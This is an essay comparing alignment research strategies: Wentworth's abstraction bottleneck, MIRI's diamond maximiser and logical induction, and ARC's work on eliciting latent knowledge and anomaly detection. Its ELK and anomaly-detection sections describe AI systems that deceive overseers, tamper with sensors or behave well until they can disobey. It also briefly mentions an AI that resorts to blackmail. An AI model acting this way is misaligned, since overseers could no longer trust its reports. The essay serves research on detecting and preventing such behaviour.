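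Programs get round this by simplifying the task. They ignore anything an action would undo, so a traveller who spends her savings on a flight still has them afterwards. Every plan that works for the real task also works for the simplified one, so anything all the simplified plans need, all the real ones need too. As Keyder and colleagues explain, a simple procedure can find the complete set of one important type of landmark for the simplified task in polynomial time, which usually means reasonably fast. However, it misses some landmarks of the real task. For example, no simplified plan has to include earning back money that was spent.

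Alignment researchers are worse off than these programs because they don't have a full list of possible actions and can't tell whether there is a ferry.

### Wentworth's robust bottlenecks

Wentworth's robust bottlenecks suit this situation better, since they only have to block many plans rather than all of them. After the ferry opens, the bridge is no longer a landmark, but three of the four routes still cross it, so someone who spent the previous year repairing it would have little to regret.

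This is the point of treating plans as predictions. A plan for the 1940 amplifier was useful as a forecast of how the work would probably go, and the tools Wentworth recommends would have stayed useful when the forecast turned out wrong.

Wentworth's *The Plan*, from 2021, had two main steps. The first was to clear up basic confusions about agency, or what it means for a physical system to have goals and a model of the world. The second was "ambitious value learning", or building an AI that correctly learns human values and optimises for them. Wentworth thought the plan had a better than even chance of working in time. Abstraction came first because several questions seemed to depend on it: how to pick out an agent inside a larger system, whether an AI's notion of a tree or a car matches the human one, and how to translate an AI's concepts into ours without losing anything important.

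*The Plan − 2023 Version* argues for the bottleneck by following three quite different approaches until each gets stuck. One is interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The hope is to find a good target among the AI's own concepts and redirect the AI's search toward it. Researchers usually guess what the units of meaning are, such as single neurons or directions in the network's activity, and then find that one unit mixes several unrelated meanings. Wentworth blames the guessing, because the right units depend on the network and the world it learned from, and identifying them is a question about abstraction.

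The second approach tries to better understand agents in general. For example, a researcher might want a mathematical test for whether a simulated world contains something that copies itself, as a bacterium does. Wentworth estimates that about 80% of the difficulty is in defining what makes one thing a copy of another. The third approach starts from the worry that people are so bad at working out what they want that they first need better ways to do philosophy. Wentworth estimates that 60–80% of philosophy consists of making intuitive concepts precise, which is again the problem of abstraction.

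These approaches differ a lot, as the claim of robustness requires. However, the same person described all three, and "abstraction" is broad enough to fit most difficulties in understanding anything. A stricter test is whether a single result would unblock all three. Wentworth hopes for one, a theorem showing that certain structures inside trained systems tend to correspond to natural structures in their surroundings. With it, interpretability researchers would know which units to look for, and the other two groups would have a way to measure what counts as a "thing". Nobody has proved such a theorem, so the three approaches may be stuck on three different problems.

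#### From human values to corrigibility

Until the change of target in 2022, Wentworth had mostly ignored corrigibility. The 2022 update to *The Plan* explains that lists of what corrigibility should include had looked like a "grab-bag of tricks", and that MIRI had tried to formalise it and found it incompatible with maximising expected utility. Wentworth also expected an AI with the right values to be fairly corrigible, since people want their AIs to be corrigible.

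Yudkowsky reversed this last point in conversation, arguing that if people value corrigibility, then anyone who wants to express human values mathematically must also express corrigibility. Wentworth concluded that the main mathematical challenges of corrigibility arise whether the target is corrigibility or human values, but warned that Yudkowsky may have meant something else.

The claim that any solution must include the mathematics of corrigibility is a simple example of a necessary-subproblem argument. Whether it holds depends on how people give an AI its values. If they write the values down as mathematics, that mathematics has to cover corrigibility. But an AI that learns its values from examples might become corrigible without anybody having a formula for it.

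Wentworth now thought that human values, corrigibility, doing what people mean and imitating humans were all candidate targets, and that researchers should find out which of them an AI can naturally express in its own concepts. Wentworth also became slightly less interested in what form values take and slightly more interested in the machinery that pursues them.

Abstraction was still the main subject three years later. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) uses a gas in a box to explain what makes an abstraction natural. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so very soon the only information that helps anyone predict the gas is its total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. This is as true for a superintelligence as for a human, so both have reason to describe the gas in the same terms. Wentworth and a colleague have developed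 a mathematical account of such summaries, which they call natural latents. It gives a good deal of detail about which information a summary should contain, but much less about how to represent that information or what laws connect the quantities. They are now looking for a way to make further progress and describe the search as wide open.

One reader of the 2025 update doubts that this will lead to a usable target. Energy may be a natural concept for any mind, but love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, and an AI might never form them. In that case, abstraction could still be a bottleneck, but even with a complete theory of it, researchers would not know how to point an AI at human values.

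### Plans that nobody has imagined

Wentworth's boldest claim, in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, is that a subproblem that blocks many of the routes people have imagined is more likely to block routes nobody has imagined yet, including whichever route the real world takes.

If the imagined plans were a random sample of workable plans, finding that they all need X would be good evidence that few workable plans can do without it. Suppose 30% of workable plans could do without X. Ten plans picked at random would then all need X only about 3% of the time. But people who read the same essays and worry about the same failures will come up with similar plans. If the ten plans are really variations on two ideas, both ideas would need X 49% of the time, so finding X in all ten would be very little evidence.

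The sample of plans is also selected. The 2025 update calls natural abstraction the most robust bottleneck for plans that are "not-otherwise-doomed", and sets aside half a dozen popular ideas that do not seem to need it. One of these is alignment by default, in which developers reward good behaviour in the usual ways, fix problems as they arise, and find that this is enough. Wentworth expects it to fail because human raters make systematic errors and the AI will learn those errors too, but has given it roughly a 10% chance. So even by Wentworth's own estimate, people might solve alignment without understanding abstraction. Someone who puts the chance at 50% will consider the bottleneck much less robust, even if they agree with everything Wentworth says about the remaining plans.

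Agreement among researchers is an outside check on whether the bottleneck is real. Partly because Christiano and Garrabrant had converged on similar questions, Wentworth guessed in 2022, with 40% confidence, that within one or two years the field would be working mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks. By the end of 2024, Wentworth had largely given up hope that alignment research would soon settle on a shared approach. That is some evidence against the bottleneck, though a field can also fail to agree for other reasons.

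Knowing why X blocks each plan is more useful than having a longer list of plans. Every route on the courier's first map used the bridge because the hospital is across the river. The courier can therefore be certain of having to cross the river somehow, even if the map leaves out ferries, tunnels or helicopters, but this does not imply that anyone should repair the bridge. The amplifier example is similar. The first transistor, which Bell Labs built in 1947, needed a sufficiently pure semiconductor, and the one it used was germanium. A researcher who had spent the early 1940s purifying silicon would have been doing useful work that the first success did not need.

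Researchers can nearly always make it more certain that any solution must solve X by describing X more broadly, but the broader description gives them less idea of what to do. For example, an aligned AI must almost certainly connect what people care about with its own concepts somehow. A mathematical theory of natural abstraction is one way to make that connection, and ordinary training might turn out to be another.

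## The problems that remain when the task is made easier: MIRI's research

Wentworth looked for bottlenecks by comparing plans. Researchers at MIRI instead imagined a much easier version of alignment and asked what they still could not do. They reasoned that anything that blocked the easier task would also block the real one.

### How MIRI chose its problems

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Soares described the method as asking what MIRI's researchers would be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for example if they had enormous computing power and only needed to give an AI a very simple goal. Soares expected the answers to be useful whatever the design of the first very capable AI.

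The question produced far more problems than three people could study. MIRI kept those that passed three filters:

- **Tractable:** people can do productive mathematical research on the problem today.
- **Uncrowded:** ordinary AI research is unlikely to solve it.
- **Critical:** people can't safely leave it to AI systems unless they have solved it themselves first.

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) used nearly the same list for MIRI's technical agenda. They also required a problem to be "focused", meaning that its solution would help people build aligned systems in particular, not just intelligent ones. They considered program verification crucial but left it out because plenty of people were already working on it. They were willing to leave computer vision to machines, since a good automated engineer could improve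 its own, but an AI with reasons to deceive its programmers can't be trusted to remove those reasons.

These filters supply some of the premises that necessity leaves out. If X is tractable, effort on it would make a solution more likely. If X passes MIRI's other two filters, neither ordinary researchers nor AI systems are likely to solve it first. No filter covers whether the solution would fit into a finished system, or whether people could solve the rest of alignment. Soares hoped to deal with fit by choosing very general problems. As for the rest, he acknowledged that MIRI could tackle only part of the challenge, and that getting developers not to cut corners was a separate problem.

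### The diamond example

Soares asks the reader to imagine a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to some robotic factories and laboratories. He asks what program it should run if the only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and the computer may take anything apart to get the carbon.

Very roughly, the program has to do three things:

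1. Model the world, using what it observes.
2. Predict what would happen under different plans.
3. Rank the predicted outcomes and carry out a plan that leads to a good one.

For some tasks, researchers already know how to do all of this by brute force. Suppose that a box displays a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers. The computer can treat every possible program, up to some length, as a guess about how the box works. It discards the programs that got past observations wrong and gives the shorter survivors more weight. It then picks the action *a* with the highest value:

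value of *a* = sum over all surviving programs *h* of w(*h*) × S(*h*, *a*)

Here w(*h*) is the weight of program *h*, and S(*h*, *a*) is the score that *h* predicts if the computer does *a*. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent with unlimited computing power, works roughly this way. The calculation is completely impractical, but people understand every step. They have to assume that the box is indestructible, because otherwise the best plan is probably to break it open and make it show the top score forever.

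To make diamonds, the computer would need to replace S(*h*, *a*) with D(*h*, *a*), the amount of diamond in the future that *h* predicts. Nobody knew how to calculate D. Each program outputs the score directly, but any information about diamonds would be somewhere inside the program's description of the world, if it has one, and that description could be in any format. Rewarding the computer for seeing diamonds doesn't help, because it could hold pictures of them up to its webcam.

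Soares and Fallenstein call this the ontology identification problem. An ontology is the set of things that a description treats as existing, such as atoms and bonds. People state their goal in one ontology and the AI's model of the world may use another, so somebody has to find the parts of the model that correspond to the things mentioned in the goal. Soares and Fallenstein also ask which kinds of model would make this possible.

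One obvious remedy is to make the computer describe everything in terms of atoms, but *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the website Arbital, explains how this could fail. Each carbon atom in the model has the label 6 and a list of the atoms bonded to it, so the computer can count the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s. Real atoms, however, have parts and obey quantum mechanics, and a computer that can only model classical atoms still has to explain the results of quantum experiments. Its simplest explanation is that it is in a world of classical atoms, where a gigantic computer is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its webcam. It would then try to make diamond in that imaginary outer world, and it isn't clear what this would lead it to do in ours.

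A person who learned some nuclear physics would simply conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons (plus electrons) all along. The Arbital article gives no formula, even a tentative one, for making an AI do the same. The problem could easily arise long before the AI discovered a new particle. A realistic AI would think about an aeroplane's wings as wings when studying flight and as atoms when studying chemistry, and it could find a more efficient way to represent diamond without any new physics.

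Some cases also require a judgement about what people value. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so someone has to decide whether a crystal made of it counts as diamond. Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, strips the task down in stages.

| Task | What it leaves out | What remains difficult |
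|---|---|---|
| Diamond maximiser on a vast physical computer | Complex human values, practical limits on computing | Reasoning about itself and about other agents, being part of the world it models, ontology identification |
| The same, on a computer outside the physical world, with no similar agents around | Also reasoning about itself and about agents like it | Mainly ontology identification |

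### Is making diamonds a special case of alignment?

The argument from diamonds to alignment goes like this:

1. Anyone who could solve alignment could also solve the diamond task.
2. Anyone who solves the diamond task must solve ontology identification.
3. So anyone who solves alignment must solve ontology identification.

The conclusion follows if the first two claims are true. The first is that the diamond task reduces to alignment. Soares compares MIRI's method to reductions in computer science, but his reductions run in the other direction. He asks whether people can reduce the diamond task to reasoning and planning procedures they already know, which would then be enough to solve it. Their failure so far shows that they are missing some knowledge, but it doesn't show that every solution to alignment must include that knowledge.

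So is the first claim true? It depends on what changes between the two tasks, and there are three main changes.

The diamond task adds computing power. This can't make a solution impossible, because any program that works on an ordinary computer would also work on a bigger one. *Unbounded analysis*, an essay on MIRI's method, says that if you can't solve a problem with infinite computing power, you "definitely can't solve" it with less. This is true if everything else stays the same.

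However, a reader of Soares's essay objected that the assumption could lead researchers to work on the wrong problem. AIXI can use one complete model of the world, so researchers naturally worry about what happens if that model turns out to contain no carbon. A real system has to switch between many rough models, and it will build its detailed models to serve goals it already has in the rough ones. The reader thought anyone building a general AI would have to make these models work together, so ordinary machine-learning researchers would solve the problem whether or not they cared about safety. If so, the problem should have failed MIRI's "uncrowded" filter.

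The diamond task also takes information away. The programmer has to specify in advance how to find diamond in any model the computer might form, whereas a real developer can show an AI examples and correct its mistakes. A problem that remains in the diamond task may therefore be one that a real developer can solve with feedback. Soares does discuss feedback from a supervisor who presses a reward button whenever the AI does something that looks useful for making diamonds. He agrees that this is much easier than building a model people can inspect, but rejects it as a general solution because a supervisor who is much less intelligent than the AI can't always judge its behaviour. He may well be right, but the diamond example doesn't show this, so it has to be argued separately.

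Arbital discusses letting the AI ask its programmers when it is unsure what counts as diamond. The difficulty could then recur in another form, since an AI told that programmers are made of carbon atoms might no longer be able to find any programmers.

Finally, the diamond task requires a maximiser. An aligned AI does what people intend, and hardly anyone wants the universe turned into diamond. Maximising also makes small errors much worse. Suppose an AI's definition of diamond wrongly includes a kind of glass, which makes up 1% of what it produces in ordinary use. Someone who orders a tonne would get about 990 kilograms of real diamond. A maximiser would make nothing but glass, because glass counts just as much and is easier to make. It needs an almost perfect definition, while an AI that fills limited orders may manage with a rough one. In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, Christiano said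 he was sceptical that the diamond task was much easier than "what we really care about".

A more modest task is a special case of alignment. A very capable aligned AI would make a tonne of diamond if people asked for it, so it must have some working connection between their idea of diamond and its own model. But that connection doesn't require anyone to have a general method for finding diamond in every possible model.

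### Concepts instead of a program

MIRI's best reply to these objections is that nobody meant to run the diamond program. Soares says the point of solving a problem in principle is to find the concepts engineers will need in practice, as they needed search trees for computer chess. His closest comparison is to probability theory. Nobody builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner, but without the theory, researchers could not check whether a system had assigned something zero probability, which would prevent the system from ever learning it.

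Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The search turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio receiver and amplified signals from nearby computers. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless somebody had thought to simulate radio waves. So to be confident in a system smarter than its designers, Soares and Fallenstein want people to understand exactly what problem it is supposed to solve and exactly why it should succeed. They thought researchers could start describing the problem before anyone had built such a system.

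This is a good reason to look for concepts, but it makes them necessary for justified trust in an AI rather than for alignment itself. An AI could be aligned without anyone being able to explain why. People would need the concepts to justify trusting it only if tests and monitoring couldn't give them enough confidence. MIRI's case is therefore much stronger if justified trust counts as part of the full problem.

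Soares defended the method further in the comments on his essay. He wrote that people in the 1970s built "expert systems" out of long lists of hand-written rules, and could have claimed that the world was too messy for anything better. Then, he said, Judea Pearl and others worked out how to represent probabilities in networks, which replaced a class of improvised solutions. The commenter jacob_cannell replied that Pearl's methods had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks finally replaced them nearly everywhere.

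Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how to make an AI build a many-layered model of the world. He strongly expected a clear explanation, and wondered whether his critic expected the programmer to say that it was just a big neural net, trained for a long time. The neural-net answer is much closer to how developers build today's leading systems. They evidently didn't need the concepts MIRI thought were missing to make AI capable. That doesn't settle whether they need those concepts to know when to trust an AI, which was the question Soares and Fallenstein cared about most.

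### Simplifying to get unstuck

Simplifying a task can be useful even when the simpler task isn't a special case of the real one. In *Problem relaxation as a tactic* (2020), the alignment researcher Alex Turner recommends dropping a problem's requirements until you can make some progress on it but still find it a little confusing. Turner notes that MIRI does this a lot.

In 2018 Turner was trying to define an AI's "impact", so that developers could penalise the AI for side effects such as broken vases. An AI penalised for every broken vase will try to stop other people from breaking them, while one penalised only for breakages that are its own fault may blackmail people into breaking vases in ways that technically don't count. Turner then added assumptions to make the problem easier. Infinite computing power didn't help, and neither did a perfect model of the world. But once Turner also assumed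 that someone could write down human preferences exactly, the answer was almost trivial: an AI has a harmful impact when it reduces how well those preferences can be satisfied.

Nobody can write down human preferences exactly, so Turner then removed that assumption. The new version penalises the AI for changing its ability to achieve *any* of a range of goals. This became a method called attainable utility preservation. More than a year later, Turner reported that it had loopholes, though not obvious ones.

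Turner used the simplified problem only to find an idea, and could then judge the idea without it. So Turner didn't have to claim that every solution to alignment must solve the simplified problem. If the simplification had produced nothing, Turner would have lost an afternoon. MIRI used simplification to decide which problems to spend years on, so for MIRI it mattered much more whether the easy task resembled the real one. Turner also warns that simplification fails on problems that aren't well posed, such as free will.

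### Logical uncertainty: a problem that MIRI partly solved

Soares and Fallenstein's agenda also included logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things you already know. They imagine a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. You might know exactly how the machine is built and still not know where the ball will come out, because deducing the answer would take too long.

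Ordinary probability theory does not allow this. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

Soares and Fallenstein argued that almost everything a smarter-than-human AI thinks about will involve logical uncertainty, since it can't work out every consequence of a plan. They therefore considered it "vitally important" to understand what would make such reasoning trustworthy. They also thought two other problems on the agenda needed a theory of logical uncertainty. Even the diamond maximiser on its vast computer might face this uncertainty, because it might have to predict other agents like itself.

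In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues gave what they called a partial solution. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% means a price of 30 cents. Every day a slow, reliable process proves more theorems, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders buy and sell.

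A trader *exploits* the market if the possible values of its trades never fall below some fixed amount, on any day, but can rise without limit. The possible values on a given day are what its trades so far would be worth under each way of labeling statements true or false that is consistent with the theorems proved by then. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader, meaning one that can compute its trades in polynomial time, can exploit the market.

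The digits of π show how much this simple rule achieves. Suppose no efficient method can predict distant digits, and the market keeps pricing shares in "this digit is a 7" at 5 cents. A trader buys them, holding no more than one unsettled share at a time to limit the risk. About one share in ten pays out $1, so 1,000 shares cost $50 and bring in about $100, and the profit keeps growing as the trader buys more. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could profit by selling instead. To leave no trader able to exploit them, prices must settle at 10 cents, which matches the 10% probability a sensible person would give.

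Garrabrant and colleagues proved many other properties in the same way, by describing a trader that would get rich if the property failed. In the long run, a reasoner that meets the criterion has consistent beliefs. It learns to recognise patterns among theorems, often well before anyone has proved the theorems. It also learns what its own probabilities are, and comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, without running into the usual paradoxes of self-reference. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation, states the theorem that such reasoners exist. For any process that proves theorems, some computable sequence of prices satisfies the criterion.

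Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm wastes computing resources, doesn't make decisions, and may take an extremely long time to show its good properties. They called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They hoped it would serve as a standard, so that engineers who used approximations could relate them to an ideal method with known behaviour. MIRI's method was supposed to produce this kind of result.

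Theorists have taken up the 2016 result on logical induction. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a theory of rational decisions, rather than beliefs, for agents that don't know every logical consequence of what they know. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the 2016 result the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, discusses programs that read each other's code and cooperate only if they can prove that the other will. While still looking for a proof, such a program could use logical induction to estimate how likely the other is to cooperate.

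These are all advances in theory. Meanwhile, AI systems have become very good at reasoning about unsolved mathematical problems. MIRI has written about an OpenAI model that autonomously disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. To do that, a system has to put effort into promising ideas before it knows whether they will work, which is reasoning under logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein were right that very capable AI would need this *ability*, but developers got it through training, without first needing a theory. That doesn't settle whether the reasoning is trustworthy in the sense Soares and Fallenstein wanted.

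### MIRI's changes of strategy

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's CEO, wrote in its January 2024 strategy update that Yudkowsky and two others founded the organisation in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. The research described here, which MIRI calls Agent Foundations, became its focus in 2013. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recast much of the agenda as obstacles facing any agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

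In 2017, MIRI moved its main effort to a new programme that involved much more engineering. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. His verdict did not cover Agent Foundations, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale. By January 2024, MIRI had made policy and communications its priorities, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term.

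The Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024. In its announcement, MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" but said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time because AI had advanced so quickly. Abram Demski, who lost his job, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. One MIRI employee, speaking only for themselves, later called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency.

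In its December 2025 fundraiser, MIRI (2025) said that it mainly works to raise the alarm about superintelligence and does a small amount of in-house alignment research. That was still its emphasis in September 2026, when Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the first anniversary of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by reviewing a year of AI incidents and giving away 1,000 copies.

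In these announcements, MIRI lowered its estimate of how much its research could achieve before somebody built a dangerous system, but it didn't withdraw the claim that the problems are necessary. A successful halt would remove that deadline, and one reader of the 2024 announcement asked why MIRI would stop sponsoring research on problems that it thought people would need to solve during a pause. A staff member replied that MIRI's leaders as a group didn't have enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it, though the staff member still thought it was good that the work existed. Yudkowsky and Soares had gone further in the January update. They thought that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at all at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first find a way to make people smarter.

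## Getting a model to report what it knows: ARC's case for one central subproblem

MIRI asked what would remain difficult for a programmer with an impossibly large computer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) started from how developers train AI today and arrived at a closely related problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report facts it relies on but people cannot see for themselves. They call this problem ELK and consider it central to alignment.

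### The vault and the two reporters

ARC's example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owners to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI's predictor uses what the camera has shown so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and a model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for actions that lead to a highly rated video.

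People rate a video highly if it shows the diamond sitting safely on its pedestal. But the video would look the same if a thief had put a screen in front of the camera and taken the diamond. To predict that video, the predictor has to account for the screen, so in some sense it "knows" about the theft. More cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

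They would rather ask the AI what happened. So they add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. They train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it will stay honest in harder ones. Two very different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's calculations and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

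Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and leaves no sign that a person could notice | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters give the same answers throughout training, so they get the same score, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce. If people label a few cases wrongly, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes. An AI that chose its plans with a human simulator's help would again have an incentive to fool the camera.

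### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues study the problem as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter. The situation may be unlikely, but the breaker must be able to fill in the details without contradicting anything known about the world. The reporter must also give a plainly wrong answer to a question that the model understands and has the information to answer. If the breaker succeeds, the builder has to propose something else.

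These are some of the rounds they describe:

| Builder's proposal | Breaker's reply |
|---|---|
| One person operates the vault, tries to fool the others, and then labels what really happened | The reporter could simulate an ideal observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. It would still miss tricks that only the AI understands. |
| AI assistants teach people the science they need to follow what happened | Ordinary training may acquire some knowledge much more cheaply than any process people can follow |
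| People adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best | That model may contain nothing they recognise as a diamond |
| Training favours the simplest reporter | If the predictor is large enough, translating it is more complicated than simulating a person |
| Training favours reporters that need little computation, including the predictor's own | Suppose a thief rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal. A reporter can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe before the predictor has worked out whether it is. |

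The third reply is ontology identification, which MIRI had posed for its diamond maximiser. The translation would be easy if, for example, the predictor recorded what is at each point in space, because the reporter could search those points for the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the predictor's calculations don't resemble anything a person would call a concept.

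All of their proposals failed in the game. They were still encouraged, because several of the penalties seemed to deal with the simplest version of the human simulator, and they were no longer sure that the problem had any fundamental difficulty.

### Why study the worst case

Requiring a method to survive every plausible story sets a very high bar, and Christiano explains why he does so in *My research methodology* (2021). Most ways of preventing an AI from strategically deceiving people depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as what larger neural networks will learn. A method that works in the worst case would not depend on them. The research may also go faster, because thinking of one way for a method to fail is often easier than predicting how it will behave in practice. Christiano and colleagues add that a method could work for human-level AI but fail soon afterwards, too late for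 anyone to develop another.

In one of the stranger failure stories, an AI predicts the world by simulating every atom. Christiano noticed that this is impossible, because the computer running the simulation would have to simulate itself. But an AI could still use a less detailed model that was just as unfamiliar to people, so a version of the story remained possible.

Real neural networks are unlikely to reason as neatly as the ones in these stories. Christiano replies that powerful models will probably do some reasoning of this kind along with much else, and that a method that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on complicated reasoning. A reader of the essay pointed out that the method depends heavily on what counts as plausible, and that a loose enough standard turns it into general paranoia. Christiano agreed that plausibility is a matter of degree but saw no need for a precise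 cutoff.

Christiano and colleagues say they do not claim that their methodology is necessary for aligning powerful AI. As with other worst-case requirements, aligning the AIs people actually build may not require a method this strong.

### The argument by elimination

Christiano and colleagues argue that people must somehow "deal with or avoid" the risk that powerful AIs know crucial facts and don't report them. They consider three beliefs that someone who is optimistic about alignment might hold:

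1. ELK will turn out to be easy. Training on questions people can answer will produce honest answers to harder ones, or some other practical method will work.
2. ELK will be a problem for superintelligent AI, but people can get by with weaker AIs whose work they are able to check. Those AIs will then help to make the world safer, perhaps by solving alignment themselves.
3. ELK will be a real problem that nobody ever fixes, and things will go well anyway.

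They had not spoken to anyone who held the third belief. Holding it would mean trusting AIs to build a complicated factory without being able to tell whether the factory made drones designed to kill everybody. So the optimists they knew were relying, at least implicitly, on ELK being easy or on weaker AIs being enough.

This is a good reason not to ignore ELK. But if either of those hopes comes true, separate work on ELK will have been unnecessary. If ELK is easy, developers will solve it incidentally through ordinary training or other practical work. If weaker AIs are enough, people may never have to solve ELK themselves. In the formula for the value of work on X, the first hope lowers the chance that ELK stays unsolved without this work. The second lowers either that chance or the chance that ELK is needed.

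The argument therefore also needs the premise that neither hope is safe to rely on. Christiano and colleagues believe this, and call a worst-case solution ARC's "plan A" because it would remove the need for luck. They also considered whether people could avoid building AIs that choose plans nobody understands, but feared that such AIs would be so effective that someone would build them despite the risk.

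They also give reasons to work on ELK even if they never find a worst-case solution:

- Knowing how the best training methods could fail tells developers what to measure and watch for.
- If a method starts to fail in practice, developers will have alternatives ready.
- Knowing when ELK becomes difficult helps people judge how far they can trust the methods they use to check weaker AIs.
- If people want to hand alignment research over to AIs, doing some of it first will show whether the task is feasible and make the AIs' work easier to oversee.

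These benefits hold even if ELK isn't a necessary subproblem. They make it more likely that one of the two hopes will come true, or at least that people will notice if it isn't going to. This seems a stronger case for the research than the elimination argument, which mainly shows that somebody has to have an answer.

Experiments on present-day language models bear on the first hope. In November 2025 Anthropic published a comparison of techniques for making models honest and for detecting their lies on its *Alignment Science Blog*. The researchers tested the techniques on a varied set of "model organisms", models deliberately given a fault, in this case dishonesty, so that it can be studied. Such an experiment needs an independent way to tell when a model is lying, which nobody has in the hard cases of ELK. A technique that made a model say whatever the researchers believed could also do very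 well in the experiment. Good results would therefore make it more likely that ELK is easy, but could not rule out a human simulator.

### The odds, and the two halves of ELK

Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. His co-authors had different views. Even if no worst-case solution exists, alignment may be possible, because either of the two hopes could still come true.

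*My research methodology* gives similar odds for alignment as a whole. Christiano guessed a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story. The essay also gives about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and only empirical work will matter, so Christiano wanted theoretical and experimental work to proceed in parallel.

Christiano and colleagues very tentatively divide ELK into two difficulties: ontology identification in a predictor that reasons in an orderly way, and learned optimisation, in which training produces a predictor that does some goal-directed reasoning of its own. They couldn't say whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

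ARC is also fairly sceptical of research that assumes one of these problems is solved in order to study the other, because a key difficulty could fall outside both problems as the researchers had defined them. Suppose one team builds a translator for predictors that have no goals, and another builds a detector for hidden goals that relies on a working translator. Both tools might fail on a predictor whose goals affected how it stored facts about the diamond. ARC spent most of its own effort on ontology identification, but treated it as a starting point and did not assume that the rest was solved.

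### Asking whether the diamond appears for the normal reason

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) changed the question with *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which starts from a set of videos in which the diamond really did stay in the vault. Researchers look for an explanation of how the predictor's calculations lead it to predict a picture of a diamond in these cases. When the predictor predicts such a picture in a new case, they ask whether the same explanation applies.

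Suppose the normal explanation for the video is that the camera picks up light from an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes. A thief then replaces the diamond with a convincing fake between two frames. The picture stays the same, but now because somebody studied the diamond and made an object to match it. A detector that picked up this change in cause could raise an alarm without translating the predictor's calculations into human concepts. In principle, the same method could catch an AI that behaves well during training only to survive until it can safely disobey.

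A detector of this kind would have to ignore harmless changes, such as a cleaner moving the diamond. It would also need a definition of "explanation". A full mathematical proof is unrealistic for a large neural network, so ARC tried to define *heuristic arguments*, which start from the assumption that the parts of a calculation are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

For example, when three coins are tossed, the first and second both land heads a quarter of the time, and so do the second and third. If these two events were independent, they would happen together 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the time. Pointing out that both pairs include the second coin corrects the estimate to 1/8, because all three coins have to land heads. For a neural network, an explanation would be a list of many such corrections.

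In 2022 ARC divided its work among defining explanations, using them to detect anomalies, and finding them. It expected finding explanations to be very difficult and thought there was a good chance it would be impossible.

### Estimating what a network will do without sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which it set out in *Competing with sampling*. Developers usually estimate how often a model misbehaves by sampling, or running it on many random inputs and counting the failures. Sampling won't reveal a catastrophic failure that happens on one input in a billion billion. Such a failure still matters because it could become much more common when the model's circumstances change.

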